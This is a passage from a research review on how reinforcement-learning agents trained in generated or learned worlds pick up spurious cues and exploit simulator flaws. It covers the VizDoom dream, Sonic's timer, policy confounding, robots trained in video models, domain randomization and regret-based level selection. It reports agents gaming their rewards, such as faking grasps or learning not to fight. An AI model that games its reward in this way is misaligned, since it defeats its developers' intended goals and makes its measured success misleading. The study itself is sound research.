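A less obvious regularity is that every task has a solution. Developers have good reason to ensure this, because *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) found that only 48.6 percent of the tasks in unfiltered, model-written web environments could be completed. Szot and colleagues keep a task only if the success check fails at the start and passes after a solver program has run. But an agent that never meets an impossible task may learn that a solution always exists. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) reports a similar effect in mathematics, where standard reinforcement learning made models more likely to answer unanswerable questions. Making 10 percent of the training problems unanswerable counteracted this with little loss of accuracy.

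*PhantomEnvironments* (2026) found a different shortcut when training search agents in fictional worlds built by rules. On one type of question, agents were rewarded for copying the question word for word into the search box, and training on such questions backfired.

The order of records could also reveal the answer. In Szot and colleagues' system, the language model first writes the records needed for the task and then adds distracting ones. If the records stay in that order, the needed ones will usually be near the top.

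| Cue | What an agent could learn | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A tag or format instruction | Which tool to use | Observed with planted cues (Yang and colleagues) |
| The wording of the question | To copy it as a search | Observed in rule-built worlds (*PhantomEnvironments*) |
| Every task is solvable | To give an answer even when there is none | Similar effect observed in maths (*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*) |
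| Matching colours on the same side | To ignore colour | Link found in a generated task, no agent trained on it (Faldor and colleagues) |
| A folder called "data" | To use whatever file is there | Hypothetical |
| The right record comes first | To pick the top record | Hypothetical |
| Certain names for the right customer | To look for those names | Hypothetical |

### Why a high diversity score can leave the link intact

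A language model can combine twenty kinds of business, ten kinds of file and five kinds of edit into 1,000 different tasks, yet the right file could be in the "data" folder in every one. A diversity score measures how much whole tasks differ from one another, whereas the spurious correlation is a single conditional probability, the chance that the right file is in "data" given everything else about the task. Adding more kinds of business raises the score but doesn't change that probability.

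Embeddings make the link even harder to see, because a folder name is one word in a long description. OMNI-EPIC's grid also discards detail by reducing each embedding to two numbers. When Schaeffer and colleagues did the same with their metaphors, the two numbers captured only 25 to 41 percent of the variation. They also found that a measure of spread can rise without many new ideas. Telling models to answer as a poet who avoids clichés more than tripled one such measure, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which wasn't statistically significant.

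A novelty filter can even preserve a spurious link between the right file and its location. The best pair of tasks for breaking that link would differ only in where the right file is. Their embeddings would be almost the same, so a filter that compared individual tasks would probably discard one of them. (*Agent World Model* compares whole scenarios, so its filter wouldn't do this.) Faldor and colleagues mention kicking a ball into a goal at slightly different positions as an example of tasks that are learnable but not meaningful. Yet CoinRun agents learned to go for the coin because its position varied during training.

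When the world is made of code, a more direct test would be to have a program guess the right file from only folder names, dates and the order of the files, without reading the instruction. With four similar files in each world, it should be right about a quarter of the time. If it is right 95 percent of the time, those features reveal which file is right. Nobody would have to suspect "data" beforehand or read the tasks, but the program could detect only features it had access to. The solver programs that Szot and colleagues already generate could help identify the right records.

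### What the usual remedies would change

Giving the generator different personas or starting points may weaken its defaults. In the metaphor experiment, the strongest prompts cut the most common idea's share from 48 percent to about 34 percent of the answers that could be classified. But the share of answers that couldn't be classified roughly doubled, so the true drop is uncertain. A similar drop for the "data" folder could matter. Starting from different websites or skills mainly changes the topic, so environments about a bakery and a hospital can still both keep their files in "data".

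Using several generator models helps only if their defaults differ. The 15 models that so often compared time to a river came from three companies. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining models may not produce real diversity when their training overlaps.

Yang and colleagues changed the reward instead of the tasks. The agent lost half a point for each tool call that a second language model judged unnecessary. This cut the extra searching to 0.3 points or less without lowering accuracy, and the judge didn't need information about the cue. The penalty would be less useful for the price lists, where opening "data" is usually necessary and the mistake is failing to check what is inside.

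If a cue is known, the simplest remedy is to use ordinary code to move the files and rename the folders at random after the language model has finished. This breaks the correlation however strongly the model tends to repeat it, but someone must first think to vary the folders.

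## Agents that learn from flaws in a simulator: the VizDoom dream and related cases

World models copy habits from their data, as in Push-T, but they also make mistakes about how a world works, and an agent can learn to exploit those mistakes. In an early example, *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) trained an agent entirely inside a learned copy of a scenario from VizDoom, a research version of the shooting game Doom. Monsters across the room throw fireballs, and the player has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

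Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games in which the player moved at random. One network learned to compress each picture into 64 numbers. Another learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. Together the two networks formed a playable copy of the game, which Ha and Schmidhuber call a dream. They then evolved a very small controller, with 1,088 adjustable weights, to survive as long as possible inside the dream.

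In early experiments, the agent found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting during some attempts. When a fireball did start to form, the agent could move in a way that extinguished it. Neither tactic works in the real game. The controller also received the prediction network's internal state, which made flaws easier to find. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

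Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to make the dream more random. The prediction network gives probabilities for several possible next moments, and the program draws one of them. Raising a setting called temperature makes the program draw unlikely moments more often, while at a low temperature it nearly always draws the most probable one. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested each one in 100 attempts at the real game.

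| Temperature | Average score in the dream | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | – | 210 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, because the program never sampled the outcome in which a fireball appears. The agent could survive without a trick and didn't learn to dodge, so it did slightly worse in the real game than random play. At higher temperatures, fireballs appeared and moved erratically, so a trick that relied on one exact prediction often failed, and dodging became worthwhile. Too much randomness made the dream too hard to learn from. The scores in the dream did not show that 1.15 was the best setting, so finding it required testing agents in the real game.

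### Exploits, cues and goals

Suppose a generator of houses tends to draw a faint shimmer on the floor near keys. If touching the shimmer makes a key appear in the agent's hand, the agent may learn to touch it for the reward. This is an exploit, like putting out the fireballs, because the simulator gets the result of an action wrong and rewards the agent for something that would earn no reward in reality.

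If the shimmer has no such effect, the agent may still use it as a cue, searching the shimmering room first but picking up the key wherever it finds it. Or the agent may come to pursue the shimmer itself, walking past a key in plain view to get to the shimmer. Only this last agent has a proxy goal. In VizDoom, the evidence shows an exploit, since the agent was rewarded for surviving and survived by means that the real game doesn't offer.

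### A timer in the corner of the screen

The best evidence of agents using irrelevant cues comes from an ordinary game, Sonic the Hedgehog. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 levels, rewarding them for moving right, and tested them on 11 others. A map of the pixels that most influenced the agent highlighted the scoreboard and timer, as well as clouds and background textures. All of these track progress, since the background slides backwards as the character runs forwards, and the game responds the same way every time, so the timer roughly indicates how far a practised agent has got.

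Song and colleagues had better evidence than pixel maps, which are hard to interpret, as the CoinRun studies found. An agent that saw only the scoreboard could still reach the training target of 5,000 points. When the researchers blacked out the scoreboard during training, the average reward on new levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. The standard deviation between runs was 40. The agents had apparently been using the scoreboard to judge where they were in a level, but nothing suggests that they pursued it as a goal.

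Song and colleagues call this observational overfitting. The rules of the game stay fixed, but the agent relies on parts of the picture that differ between levels and have no effect on what happens. They also built a simple control problem that shows why training may not prevent it. The agent's input contained 100 numbers that described the situation the same way in every level and 1,000 that described it differently in each level. In a single training level, a policy that weights the shared numbers by α and the level-specific ones by 1 − α performs perfectly for any α, but in a new level it works only if α = 1. Adding more level-specific numbers widened the gap between training and test performance, while deeper or wider networks narrowed it.

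Details in Genie 4, a world model, can drift as a session goes on, and an agent might learn to tell from the drift how long it has been playing. This is a guess, since no one has looked for it.

### Correlations that the agent creates

Anyone who looked at the Sonic levels could see the timer. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) describes policy confounding, in which the agent's own behaviour produces the correlation, so it isn't in the levels themselves.

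In one of their mazes, the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and then walks to the far end, where there is a goal of each colour. It earns 1 point for the matching goal and loses 1 for the other. It can remember the signal, and at first it has to. But it also loses a tenth of a point for each step, so it settles into taking one short path after a green signal and another after a purple one. From then on, its position reveals which signal it saw, and it can forget the colour. The maze itself doesn't link either path to a colour, so an agent that wandered at random could be on either path after either signal.

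The formal definition compares observing a situation with imposing it. When the agent follows its habit, it goes to the green goal only after a green signal, so the reward there is always +1. If someone places the agent at the green goal regardless of the signal, the reward may be +1 or −1. Position seems sufficient to predict the reward only because of the agent's habit.

To test this, Suau and colleagues added a patch of ice that slid the agent from one path to the other. They trained agents with PPO, a common algorithm that learns only from the agent's latest attempts. Averaged over ten runs, the agents first improved in both the ordinary and the icy maze, then got worse in the icy one as they settled into their habit. DQN, an algorithm that learns from a store of past attempts, avoided the problem when the store held 100,000 steps but not when it held 10,000. Replacing a fifth of the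 PPO agent's actions with random ones also prevented the decline in this maze. Random actions weren't always enough in a second environment, where the agent had to fetch a key before opening a door and learned to treat being near the door as proof that it had the key.

An agent that slides across the ice and walks to the wrong goal has probably misjudged which goal is the right one, using its position as a cue, although its behaviour looks like goal misgeneralization. Either way, a program that counted colours and paths across thousands of these mazes would find no link between them. To find one, it would have to examine recordings of the agent's attempts. Suau and colleagues leave open how often this happens in realistic settings, but *Breaking Habits* (2025), a follow-up, lists several earlier studies that found signs of it, including the one on Sonic.

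### Detecting hallucinations

Researchers now call a world model's plausible-looking errors hallucinations. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a 350-million-parameter model on 200 simulated tasks and sorted its errors into three kinds. First, the model sometimes redraws an unfamiliar scene as a familiar one. In a new maze, for example, it may put the agent and the goal in the right places but surround them with the walls of a maze from its training data. Second, it may ignore the agent's action. Third, it may produce impossible events, such as a ball in Pong that jumps back into play after a point. Hansen and Wang trace all three to situations that are rare in the training data.

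They also found three warning signs that a program can measure without labels or further training:

- The model's prediction changes when the program turns it into a picture and then back into the model's internal code.
- The prediction is still shifting in the later steps of generating it.
- Repeated predictions of the same moment, from different random starting points, disagree.

After an adjustment for how much movement each task involves, all three closely tracked the model's actual errors, with an absolute rank correlation of about 0.80 across 9,000 unseen clips. *MEND* (2026) can also locate the errors within a prediction. At best, its detector ranks a hallucinated prediction above a sound one 80 percent of the time.

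The warning signs can guide the collection of new data. On ten unfamiliar tasks, Hansen and Wang used one of them to choose 50 new attempts per task that they expected the model to get wrong. Further training on these attempts raised a planner's average score from 0.28 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on the same number of attempts by human players raised it to 0.36.

These detectors don't need a person to watch the worlds, but they respond to what is unfamiliar to the model. If a generator had learned to put keys beside red doors, they probably wouldn't flag a key there, but they might flag the key on the kitchen table. *HaWMPO* (2026) uses a hallucination score to limit the influence of unreliable imagined attempts on a robot's training. If such a score also flagged rare but correct scenes, the method would reduce the influence of the exceptions that could teach the agent to look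 for keys. None of these studies tested for this.

### Robots trained inside video models

Exploits have become a practical problem because researchers now use reinforcement learning to improve robot policies inside video models. The video model generates the result of each movement, and a second model usually judges whether the attempt succeeded. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows a case where the video ends with a successful grasp but the same movements fail on the real task. Training on many such videos teaches the robot to produce false successes.

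WoVR limits this in three ways. The video model always receives the first frame of the attempt as input, which stops the scene from drifting. Some imagined attempts begin just before a critical moment, such as the grasp, so that errors have less time to build up. Partway through training, the researchers also record the improved policy in the real environment and retrain the video model on those recordings.

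On a set of simulated tasks, these measures raised the average success rate of a weakly trained policy from 40.5 to 69.5 percent. An earlier method, which treated the video model as an ordinary simulator, reached 50.9 percent with the same amount of real data. On a real robot arm, WoVR raised success from 51 to 80 percent over three tasks. A successor, *WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), divides long tasks into stages and trains the policy on each stage from its own starting point. It also smooths the robot's random exploration, because jerky movements made the video model less accurate. Success on a four-stage phone-packing task rose from 30 to 75 percent.

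Short attempts have a mathematical justification. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real world. The paper proves that, given a continuous range of policies, every model with errors that affect the ranking of policies is exploitable, except models in which all policies score the same. It also proves a limit on the size of the reversal. Let δ be the model's largest error in the probability of what happens next, and H the number of steps over which rewards effectively count. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, one policy can't outscore another by more than δH² in the model and also score lower by more than δH² in the real world. With δ = 0.001 and 10 steps, the limit is 0.1 out of a possible 10 points, or 1 percent. With 100 steps, it is 10 out of 100, or 10 percent.

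This guarantee covers only what happens after the agent acts, since the definition assumes the model and the real world have the same starting states. A key beside a red door is part of the starting state, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

In some designs, a flaw can affect training in more than one way. In *RoboScape-R* (Tang, Shang and colleagues, 2025), world models supply the reward as well as the pictures. One model generates an image of the finished task, and the robot earns reward when its surroundings resemble that image. *World-Gymnast* (2026) uses a vision-language model as the judge. The paper acknowledges that the judge can hallucinate and leaves preventing reward hacking to future work.

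### A collapse that was invisible from inside

Scores from inside a world model are a poor way to catch exploits. *GroundedDream* (2026) compared robot policies in video models and in a conventional simulator, and found that two of the video models overestimated success, especially for the weaker policies, which made good and bad policies look more alike.

*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (Kieto, 2026) describes a larger failure, in a policy trained to control a team of five heroes in a battle game. The policy practiced only in a learned model of the game, the "dream", but Kieto tested it in the real game after every update. In two early runs, it repeatedly rose to about 30 wins in 60 games and then fell to eight or fewer within six updates. The rewards and deaths recorded in the dream barely tracked these collapses, while kills and deaths in the real game fell closely with the wins.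 The policy was learning not to fight, because the dream over-rewarded experience gained in safety and the reward penalized deaths.

Kieto removed the death penalty, kept retraining the world model on the policy's latest real games, and penalized the policy for straying from the version that had won real games most often. The policy then won 421 of 600 real games from one side of the map. It won none from the other side, but the game's built-in opponent also never wins from that side when it plays itself. In a separate comparison, retraining the world model alone added 9.2 percentage points. The project needed about 46,000 real games, mostly to choose between versions of the policy. Few robotics groups could run that many real trials.

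The winning policy still seemed to be influenced by a flaw in the dream, where heroes died less than half as often as they should have. In the real game, the policy lost 3.3 heroes for every one it killed. Kieto presents the link between the flaw and these losses as an inference, partly because an earlier version of the policy already played in much the same style.

### Why real performance may not reveal a wrong goal

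An exploit works only where the simulator's flaw exists. The real VizDoom has no movement that puts out fireballs, so an agent that relied on one would soon be hit and would score much lower than it did in the dream. Smaller exploits can be masked by a general improvement, as the battle game suggests. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports that some robot policies partly collapsed into movements that earned reward only in the world model, but argues that real gains remain possible if such errors don't dominate training. Even so, the more an agent relies on an exploit, the lower its real score, so testing in the real environment discourages that reliance.

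An agent with a proxy goal can pass the same test. If keys in real homes lie beside red doors nine times out of ten, an agent that seeks red doors will find the key in 90 percent of homes, using skills that work in reality. Developers who keep whichever version scores best in a sample of these homes have only a weak reason to reject it. If the agent instead pursued a shimmer that exists only in generated houses, the wrong goal would be easier to detect, because the agent would have nothing to look for in a real house. Its score would drop, though the developers might blame poor vision or clumsy movement.

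These studies show agents exploiting flaws in learned simulators and following cues in games and mazes that people built, but none shows an agent learning to pursue an artifact of a learned simulator. The experiments inside video models measured how often the robot succeeded. They didn't separate the target from its usual surroundings to test which one the robot would approach. A developer whose robot scored 100 percent in simulation and 90 percent in real homes would probably attribute the difference to the usual drop in performance outside the simulator.

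## Randomizing incidental features: robots trained in simulation

Tests in the real world can miss a wrong goal, so developers can also try to prevent one by changing the training levels. The oldest way to do this is domain randomization, in which chosen features of the levels vary at random according to a fixed distribution. *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017) traces the idea to 1997, when Jakobi suggested completely randomizing every simulator feature that has no basis in reality. Roboticists adopted the method so that robots trained in crude simulators would work in real rooms, but it can also break a spurious correlation.

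### Random colours on a simulated table

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks to locate an object on a table from a single camera image. The training images for this task all came from a simple, unrealistic renderer. For each image, a program gave the objects, table, floor, background and robot new textures, each a random colour, a gradient or a checker pattern. It also changed the number and position of the lights, moved the camera within a 10 by 5 by 10 centimetre box, and put up to ten distracting objects on the table. The researchers chose which features to vary and their ranges, and kept the table's height fixed.

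On 480 real photographs of eight geometric shapes, the detectors were off by about 1.5 cm on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. A robot using two of the detectors picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts in increasingly cluttered scenes.

Because the object's colour changed from image to image, a detector could recognize the object only by its size and shape. The same reasoning applies to goals. Let G be the location of the goal and F an incidental feature, such as the location of a red door. If a program chooses F without regard to G, then

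P(G | F) = P(G),

so seeing the feature doesn't help to predict where the goal is. An agent that heads for the red door will find the key only by luck, and it will lose reward in most levels. Randomly placed coins weakened CoinRun's link between the coin and the end of the level in the same way.

Randomizing one feature doesn't make up for leaving out another. When Tobin and colleagues left distracting objects out of a detector's training images but still varied the textures, lights and camera, its error on real photographs containing such objects rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm. Its error on photographs of the object alone barely changed.

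### A robot hand and ranges that widen automatically

Choosing the ranges manually takes a lot of trial and error. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI automated this step in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*. Ordinary software worked out how to solve the cube, and a five-fingered robot hand had to make the moves without dropping it. They trained the hand's policy only in simulation.

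Training starts in a single simulated environment, with values measured on the real robot. The program then repeatedly picks one feature, such as the cube's size, sets it to one end of its current range, and tests the policy there. After 240 such tests, it widens the range if the policy averaged at least 20 successful moves per attempt, and narrows it if the average was 10 or fewer. By the end, the simulated cube ranged from 4.9 to 6.6 cm across, and gravity from about 60 to 140 percent of normal.

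Akkaya and colleagues compared this automatic method with hand-chosen ranges on a simpler task, turning a block to a requested position. After equal training, the automatic version averaged 13.3 successes in a row on the real hand, against 2.7 for the hand-chosen ranges, which the team hadn't retuned for its new hardware. The best Rubik's cube policy, which trained for months, completed half of a difficult sequence in six of ten trials and the whole sequence in two. A policy trained for two weeks with hand-chosen ranges never got halfway.

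Size and gravity affect how the hand should move, so they aren't incidental features. The policy had a memory, and Akkaya and colleagues found evidence that it used the first few moves to infer what kind of cube the hand was holding. Randomizing these features taught the policy to adapt to them, whereas an agent should learn to ignore variation in an incidental feature such as the colour of a door.

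### The feature nobody listed

People still chose which features to vary in the Rubik's cube simulation, including friction, motor delays, the angle of the spotlights and the glossiness of surfaces, while the program automatically set the ranges. An incidental feature that ought to vary in training is called a nuisance variable, and one that no designer has listed is an unknown nuisance variable.

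Suppose a generator puts the key away from the red door in only one house in 100,000. The designer, who hasn't noticed this pattern, randomizes twenty other features, including the wallpaper, flooring and lighting, with ten options for each. That allows 10²⁰ combinations, so a million houses will almost certainly all be different. The key is still away from the red door in only about ten of them, so an agent that goes to the red door earns about 999,990 points out of a million.

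For comparison, the smallest share of random coins that helped in CoinRun was 2 percent, which would be 20,000 houses in a million. (Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how rare the exceptions can become in a maze game before domain randomization fails.)

Even a designer who suspects that an agent is relying on the doors could choose the wrong feature to randomize. If she repaints every door in one of ten random colours, an agent that seeks red doors will fail in about nine houses out of ten. But the key is still beside the same kind of door, so an agent that seeks that kind of door in any colour can earn 999,990 points. She would also have to move the key to break this link.

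### Randomizing the prompt

When a model generates the world, the designer can randomize the prompt. *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI*, a 2025 report on NVIDIA's Cosmos models, gives an example. The researchers recorded 100 demonstrations of a two-armed robot putting a grey apple into a bowl. They used a video model, Cosmos-Transfer2.5, to make five altered copies of each recording.

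The prompt had blanks for the table, the colours of the apple and bowl, the lighting and an extra sentence about the background. A language model suggested ways to fill the blanks, and people decided what went in them. The rest of the prompt was the same every time, including a black cooking range, white cabinets and a black curtain on the right.

They tested the resulting policy three times in each of ten real scenes. It succeeded in 24 of 30 attempts, compared with 5 for a policy trained with ordinary image changes, such as brightness and blur, and 1 for a policy trained on the original recordings alone. The new policy succeeded in only one of three attempts each with a beige and a black tablecloth, although the table was among the features that varied. It succeeded every time with the drawers and oven door open, which the prompt didn't mention. With so few attempts per scene, the differences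 between scenes could be due to chance.

The policy trained on the original recordings failed two of its three attempts even in the original scene. The researchers attribute this to variations that people can't perceive. If they are right, nobody could have listed those features by looking at the scene.

Choosing the words in a prompt at random also doesn't guarantee that the features in the picture will be independent. *Controllable Coupled Image Generation via Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that changing the object in a prompt visibly changed the background, even when the random seed and the description of the background stayed the same. The named object can affect the layout, lighting and texture. A designer who randomly asks for a brass or a plastic key might therefore get brass keys in dim old houses and plastic ones in bright new houses, so that the key's material predicts the lighting.

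Image models also add things that nobody asked for. In *Hallucination as an Upper Bound*, Kasaei and Rohban (2025) give the examples of a horse that consistently comes with a rider and a bowl of apples that also contains oranges. They argue that the usual tests miss such additions because those tests check only whether the requested things are present. The paper proposes categories but doesn't measure how often these additions occur. The kind of addition it describes could put a red door beside every key, even if the prompts never mention doors.

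Asking for an exception may not produce one either, as Potter and colleagues found with several text-to-video models. *Image Generation from Contextually-Contradictory Prompts* (2025) reports the same problem in image models. Correcting one feature can also change others unintentionally. *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions* (2025) describes this side effect in attempts to balance the kinds of people that image models draw, and offers a method that reduces it.

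Using code for the layout avoids some of these problems. In *DemoFoundry* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent writes a program that performs a task in a physics simulator. Code randomizes the objects' positions, and a video model turns the simulation into realistic footage. Robot policies trained on this footage did better than those trained on the raw simulation, and nearly as well as those trained on the same number of real demonstrations.

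However, the system keeps only the attempts in which the program succeeds, and this filter could bring back a correlation that the random positions had removed. If the program often drops cups placed near the edge of the table, most of the remaining examples will have the cup near the middle. Wang and colleagues don't report this effect, but a designer could check for it by comparing the positions before and after the filter.

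### Changing everything except the target

A designer could instead list the few things that matter and change everything else. Tandon, Doriwala and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *Augmentron*, using 1,793 recordings of a robot putting a cup on a saucer, folding a towel and placing a flower in a vase. Their program finds the robot and the task objects, keeps those pixels, and replaces either the surroundings or the work surface with a generated image.

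Replacing half of the recordings with altered ones raised the success rate from 18.0 to 45.3 percent when unfamiliar objects were nearby, and from 50.7 to 67.3 percent on a reflective steel surface. With the unfamiliar objects nearby, the robot still completed the flower task only 32 percent of the time.

Adding more generated data had mixed results. A training set three times as large, with two thirds of it altered, raised success with unfamiliar objects to 50.7 percent but lowered success on steel to 58.7 percent. Tandon and colleagues caution that the two training runs also followed different schedules, and that they trained only one policy per task for each mixture.

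In a separate comparison, Tandon and colleagues tested a much cruder method, which kept the robot and task objects and corrupted the rest of the picture with noise and similar effects. Policies trained this way succeeded 52.0 percent of the time with unfamiliar objects, close to the 53.3 percent for RoboEngine, an earlier method that generates new backgrounds. Augmentron's policies reached 66.0 percent with a larger training set. Some of the benefit may therefore come from making the background unreliable, even if it looks unrealistic.

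This could remove an unknown nuisance variable. If a program covered everything in each house except the key with noise, the red door would disappear even if nobody had suspected it. But an agent has to see walls and doorways to get around, so the program would have to leave part of the scene visible. It would also have to find the key in every picture. Because it wouldn't change the key's position, the agent could still learn to go left if the key were always on the left.

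Akkaya and colleagues used a related method for physical effects that their program couldn't randomize because the simulator didn't include them. At the start of each attempt, they created a neural network with random weights and used it to disturb the hand's movements and push on the cube. This worked better than training a network to be a skilled opponent. They think this is because the random networks produced more varied disturbances. But people still chose where the disturbances could act, and a random push on the cube can't reveal a link between a goal and the scenery.

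### How far sheer variety can go

The best argument for variety alone is that a good generator changes many things its users never think to list. *Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds* (Choi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for this. The robot had to pick up a named object and place it on another, with several distracting objects nearby. GPT-4o turned each task description into a plan of the scene, a second system generated the objects and background, and an automatic check discarded physically implausible scenes.

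Training in 50 such scenes instead of one raised success in unfamiliar scenes by up to 24.7 percentage points. This study is also the source of the real-world gains that *EmbodiedGen V2* cites, which were measured in 240 trials across 12 scenes. Nobody had to list every shadow, pattern and shape that differed between the 50 scenes. If a shadow was linked to a goal in one scene but not in the others, training on all of them would weaken that link.

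Akkaya and colleagues also suggest that variety should help because a network has limited capacity. If the environments are diverse enough, it can't memorize a special solution for each and has to learn something more general. But if the red door is beside the key in nearly every house, "go to the red door" is already a general solution, so the network could still learn it.

Experiments that leave out one kind of randomization show that the others can do little to make up for it. *ARSTAG* (2026) tested a simulated robot grasping a screw, and *VLK* (2026) tested a simulated humanoid walking under changed lighting and camera positions. The table gives success rates in percent.

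| Study | Randomization left out | With all kinds | Without this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ARSTAG* | Background | 77.5 | 0.0 |
| *ARSTAG* | Table and robot height | 77.5 | 70.0 |
| *ARSTAG* | Delays and disturbed movements | 77.5 | 72.5 |
| *VLK* | Lighting | 90 | 48 |
| *VLK* | Camera | 90 | 87 |

These robots may have become incompetent rather than learned a wrong goal, but the results suggest that failing to randomize one feature can matter far more than failing to randomize another. The features that matter most also differ between studies. In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026), randomizing camera position and table height helped more than randomizing background or lighting.

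Randomizing a feature can lower performance under normal conditions, which gives designers a reason to keep their lists short. When the background stayed normal in the *ARSTAG* test, the policy trained without random backgrounds succeeded 87.5 percent of the time, compared with 72.5 percent for the policy trained with them. A test can also miss the same features that the training list leaves out. *CRAFT* (2026), for example, tests each kind of generated variation only on changes of the same kind, so a policy trained with varied lighting is tested under new lighting while everything else stays fixed. This measures the benefit of each method clearly, but it can't show whether a policy relies on a feature that nobody varied.

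More variety can even create a spurious correlation. Xing and colleagues trained a simulated robot on a set of tasks and increased the number of camera angles from two to ten, but gave each task its own angle. Success on new pairings of task and angle fell to zero, because the angle now identified the task.

Their mathematics shows how this can happen when a developer combines batches of data. Suppose one batch of houses has keys only in kitchens or halls and doors only in red or orange. The other has keys only in bedrooms or studies and doors only in blue or green. Within each batch, every combination is equally common, so the colour doesn't help to predict the room. Across both batches, however, a red door rules out the bedroom and the study. Xing and colleagues measure such a link on a scale from 0, for unrelated features, to 1, for features that determine each other. For two equally large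 batches with nothing in common, the value is

4 / (C + 4),

where C adds up the variety of rooms and colours within each batch, in bits. Two equally likely options count as one bit, so here C is 4 and the link is 0.5. With four rooms and four colours in each batch, C is 8 and the link falls to about 0.33. More variety within the batches keeps weakening the link, but it never reaches zero while the batches share no rooms or colours.

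A small amount of shared data can help more. The robot policy π0, which had followed the camera angle instead of its instruction, succeeded in 20 percent of trials when Xing and colleagues swapped the angles of its two tasks. After they added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both angles, it succeeded in 75 percent and no longer followed the angle. Generating the missing views of the original tasks with a model instead raised success to 55 percent.

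In both cases, the researchers knew that the camera angle was the misleading cue. They also studied Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings, and found that policies trained on it take shortcuts, but they couldn't identify which correlations those policies had learned.

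## Choosing training worlds by regret: the cheese mazes

Randomization can break a spurious correlation only if someone randomizes the right feature. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a way around this, an algorithm that selects training levels by how much reward the agent misses in them. A mouse that always runs to the corner of a maze misses the reward only when the cheese is somewhere else. The algorithm can therefore find the few mazes where this happens and train the mouse on them repeatedly, even if nobody knows that the corner matters.

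### Average reward and worst-case regret

Let V(π, θ) be the reward that a policy π earns on average in a level θ. The policy's regret in that level is

G(π, θ) = max_π′ V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ),

where the first term is the most that any policy could earn there. If the best possible reward is 1, a mouse that never reaches the cheese has a regret of 1. If walls block every route to the cheese, no policy can earn anything and the regret is 0.

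Ordinary reinforcement learning aims for the maximum expected value. It looks for the policy with the highest average reward over a fixed distribution of training levels, Λ:

max_π E_θ∼Λ[V(π, θ)].

The alternative is minimax expected regret:

min_π max_Λ E_θ∼Λ[G(π, θ)].

Here, for each policy, an adversary (in practice another algorithm) sets Λ to the distribution of levels on which that policy has the most regret. Training then searches for the policy whose maximum regret is lowest.

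Suppose that 0.5 percent of the training mazes are distinguishing and that a perfect mouse gets a reward of 1 in every maze. A mouse that runs to the corner gets 0 in the distinguishing mazes and 1 in the rest, so it averages 0.995. A developer who accepts any mouse within 0.01 of the best average would accept this one. But its regret in each distinguishing maze is 1, or 100 times the tolerance. If the adversary picked only those mazes, the mouse's average reward would fall to 0.

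### The two theorems

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this contrast. They call a level C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the maximum intended reward. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal also earns the maximum intended reward. Let α be the share of C-distinguishing levels in training and β the larger share after deployment. All other levels are non-distinguishing. Let ε be the largest shortfall that still counts as success.

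The first theorem applies the red-door house calculation to deployment. If total rewards lie between 0 and 1 and α ≤ ε, some policy passes training, pursues the proxy goal perfectly after deployment, and falls more than βC short of the best intended reward there. For each distinguishing level, the proof uses a behaviour that pursues the proxy goal perfectly but loses more than C of the intended reward. The resulting policy loses at most α in training and more than βC after deployment.

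The second theorem concerns minimax expected regret, the lowest worst-case expected regret any policy can achieve. A policy within ε of that minimum also earns within ε of the best possible reward after deployment, for any mix of the levels available to the adversary. The proof relies on the agent seeing the whole level, which lets one policy act optimally in every level and makes the minimum 0. Such a policy therefore has regret of at most ε on any mix of these levels, including the one after deployment, and its regret there is its shortfall from the best possible reward.

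Conversely, a policy that stays within ε of the best reward on every possible mix must be an approximate minimax policy. If the adversary finds only levels within η of the worst, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + η.

The second theorem doesn't show that any practical algorithm will reach a minimax policy, and its tolerance is much harder to meet than the first theorem's. A policy that fails completely in one maze out of 200 can still do well on average, but it would exceed the second theorem's limit on worst-case regret.

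### Three mazes with rare exceptions

To test this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three games modelled on the mazes of Langosco and colleagues. Each uses a 13-by-13 grid in which every square has a one-in-four chance of being a wall. The mouse sees the whole maze, and an attempt lasts at most 128 steps.

In the first game, the cheese is in the top left corner in ordinary levels and can be anywhere in distinguishing levels. The second game adds a dish. The cheese is on the dish in ordinary levels and apart from it in distinguishing levels, and reaching either one ends the attempt. This game is the closest match to the key beside the red door, because the proxy is an object that moves from level to level. The third game is a version of keys and chests in which only opening chests earns reward. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, while distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests,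 so a mouse that gathers every key wastes time.

The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tried training sets with no distinguishing levels and sets with only those levels. They tested every trained mouse on distinguishing levels.

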